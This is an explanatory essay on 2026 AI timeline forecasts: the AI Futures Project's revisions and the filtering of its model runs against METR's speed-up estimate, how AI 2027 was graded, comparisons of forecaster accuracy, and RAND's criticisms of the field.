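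Whether progress in the last stage speeds up without more chips depends mainly on how fast AI's research taste improves. The simulations range from a takeoff that lasts a few months to one that stalls until companies get more computing power.

With Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% on his own judgement, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo, Lifland's co-author, said he trusted the model's forecasts of takeoff less than its forecasts of when takeoff would start.

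The model doesn't estimate adoption at all, so it covers only one of the two intervals.

### The forecasts move earlier

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026. The table shows the median dates for an Automated Coder in the first two revisions.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
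| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A threefold cut removes about 1.6 doublings. At four months each, this change alone, based on one person's impression of one model, would bring the forecast date forward by about six months in a simple extrapolation.

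By August they had found a method that avoids this guess. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. If programmers work *u* times as fast with AI, they assume that *u* − 1 grows exponentially:

months to an Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((*u* needed − 1) / (*u* now − 1))

Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up needed at 20. This gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which would mean May 2028. But nobody knows the current speed-up precisely. If it was 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff that April, the same formula gives autumn 2027. If it was 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly a lower bound, it gives spring 2030.

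Lifland and colleagues also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue. They found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each method changes only the estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The rest of the model stays the same, so a mistake there would affect all three.

In the same update, they changed the model so that AI benefits from better algorithms only after a new training run. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model, as one would expect from Ord's argument about how long each cycle of AI improving AI takes.

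### Fitting the model to METR's estimate

The November revision was much larger. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up at least that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

To update the forecast, they ran the model many times with different assumptions, such as how well AI does research and how quickly ideas get harder to find. They then discarded the runs that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. The median was later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because AI was then improving more slowly than in a typical run that matched only the November figure.

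They compared this with several simpler methods:

| Method | When a SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, matching only the November speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

Overall, all the authors thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. In a recent survey, however, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

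If a model gives less than a 4% chance to something that then seems to have happened, the main possibilities are that an unlikely event occurred, that the model is wrong, or that the event didn't happen as reported. Filtering assumes the first, because it keeps the model's equations and treats the speed-up of 1.7 as a fact, even though METR itself would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall speed-up were only 1.3.

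Suppose someone gives a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7, then reads a report that is five times as likely to appear if the speed-up is that large as if it is smaller. The chance should rise to 17%, or to about 45% if the report is 20 times as likely. Filtering raises it to 100% because it discards every smaller speed-up.

Lifland and colleagues never fully trusted the model, so they had reason to give its 4% less weight than this calculation does. They also looked for mistakes in it, but couldn't reach strong conclusions. If the model was wrong about how much AI would speed up research by November, it could also be wrong about how quickly a SAR will follow.

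Some evidence suggests that the filtered runs don't describe the real world very well. In the median run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. But METR found that AI at Anthropic was mostly helping people do research, and AI did badly on Kapoor and colleagues' open-ended test. AI may be speeding up research mainly by writing code and running experiments, in which case a SAR could arrive later than February 2027. The forecast that a SAR will arrive in 2027 depends less on the filter, since several of the simpler methods also support it.

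### How AI 2027 has fared

Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared their scenario with what had happened. It found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Their preliminary estimate in July was 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%.

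The results behind the overall figure varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. AI scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, were predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. The speed-up of AI research was also behind the prediction, mostly because Lifland and Kokotajlo now think they overestimated how much AI was helping when the story began.

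The result also depends on how they combined the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging all the individual predictions gave 75%. To their credit, they preferred the first method, even though they were grading their own work and it gave the less flattering result.

At 65% of the predicted pace, everything in the story takes about 1.5 times as long. The next table shows the story's timeline stretched from April 2025, when the story was published. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated the 65% row, and the other two rows use the same method.

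| Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| As predicted | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 90% | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |

A fairly good score for 2025 only weakly supports these dates, because the story's boldest predictions are about what happens after AI automates coding. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future. Allowing for this slowdown, but not for AI's help with research, moved the dates in the 65% row to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

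### Who forecast best?

In October 2026 Todd compared predictions from the previous 18 months or so with what had happened. Almost everyone had underestimated AI. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better, but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, a good forecast would have been six to 18 months.

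Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would answer 32% of the questions on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. He attributes his mistakes partly to not knowing whether AI's faster progress since 2024 would continue. He often compromised between the faster trend and the older one, but the faster trend continued. He had also misunderstood how test scores rise. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large an advance as one from 10% to 20%, so small early gains can be a sign of large later ones.

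The forecasts were much better for what happened outside the laboratory:

| Forecast | Who made it | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | AI researchers, 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| Work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
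| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| GDP and employment by late 2026 | Most forecasters | No large effects | No large effects |

Todd chose which forecasts to include, and they cover different dates and groups of people, so his comparison isn't a controlled test. Still, the forecasts he compared were furthest off about what AI could do, closer about how much people would use it and pay for it, and right about the economy as a whole.

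### Does skill at forecasting AI carry over to its effects?

The forecasters who best predicted AI's abilities haven't shown that they predict its effects better than others do. Todd and the superforecasters disagreed about how fast AI would improve, but both expected little change in GDP or employment. They were right, but this was also the easiest forecast to make, because large economic changes within 18 months are rare with or without AI.

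Some forecasters may have been right for the wrong reason. Suppose someone expected little economic change because they thought AI would still be poor at mathematics and coding in 2026. Their economic forecast would have been correct, but they might have predicted mass unemployment if they had known how capable AI would become. To test for this, researchers would have to ask forecasters what they expect to happen if AI reaches a particular level, then check their answers once it does.

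Forecasters underestimated AI revenue. In *AI 2027*, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Yet ordinary life changed little. Revenue is a sign that customers value AI, but $100 billion is less than a thousandth of world output, so even a large error in a revenue forecast need not mean much for the economy.

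A few projects do try to forecast the effects. METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, covers what would follow if AI greatly sped up AI research. METR studied this because years of progress might happen in months, with enormous consequences for society and national security. It thought that in less than a decade, AI agents might match human researchers on difficult projects that take months. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which would leave far less time to improve such forecasts.

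A larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, plans to follow forecasts by AI experts, superforecasters and the public for three years. Its early results, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, suggest that experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about how fast and how large those effects will be. The institute had to correct an error in its report about how one question was worded. As in the 2023 survey of researchers, the result depended partly on the wording.

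Three years is long enough to learn who is good at forecasting test scores, revenue and use at work, but probably too short to learn who is right about hospitals or house building, unless AI changes them very quickly. We could therefore have good evidence about how long takeoff lasts and still wait years for any evidence about how long adoption takes.

### RAND's criticisms

Sarma and colleagues argue that the whole field is immature. Weather forecasters can check thousands of old predictions to see whether it rained on about 30% of the days when they gave a 30% chance of rain. Nobody can do this for AGI, because it hasn't arrived under most definitions and can only arrive once. Todd's comparison helps a little, but being right about tests and revenue doesn't make someone right about AGI, let alone about what follows.

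Forecasts are also hard to compare or check because forecasters define AGI differently, leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and AI models may have seen the benchmark questions during training. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to test the most influential forecasting models, much as economists and climate scientists test theirs. The AI Futures Project has made such tests easier by publishing its model's settings and letting anyone change them, but its own staff have done most of the grading of its forecasts.

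Sarma and colleagues still find it significant that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. This agreement is some evidence, but the methods aren't independent. Forecasters read one another's work and react to the same new AI models and METR reports, so they can all make the same mistake.

They recommend using forecasts as military planners use scenarios. A government can prepare for an attack, or for a short takeoff, without agreeing on how likely it is. They also want forecasts to compare the results of different decisions. For example, a minister deciding whether to speed up drug approvals needs to know how much sooner patients would get new medicines, and a median date for AGI doesn't help much with that.

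Governments could also decide in advance what evidence would make them change their plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering any plan based on a long timeline if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic's own figure for AI's share of its research was 26% in August 2026. That figure may not measure quite the same thing, but it had risen so quickly since March that an annual review could easily come too late.
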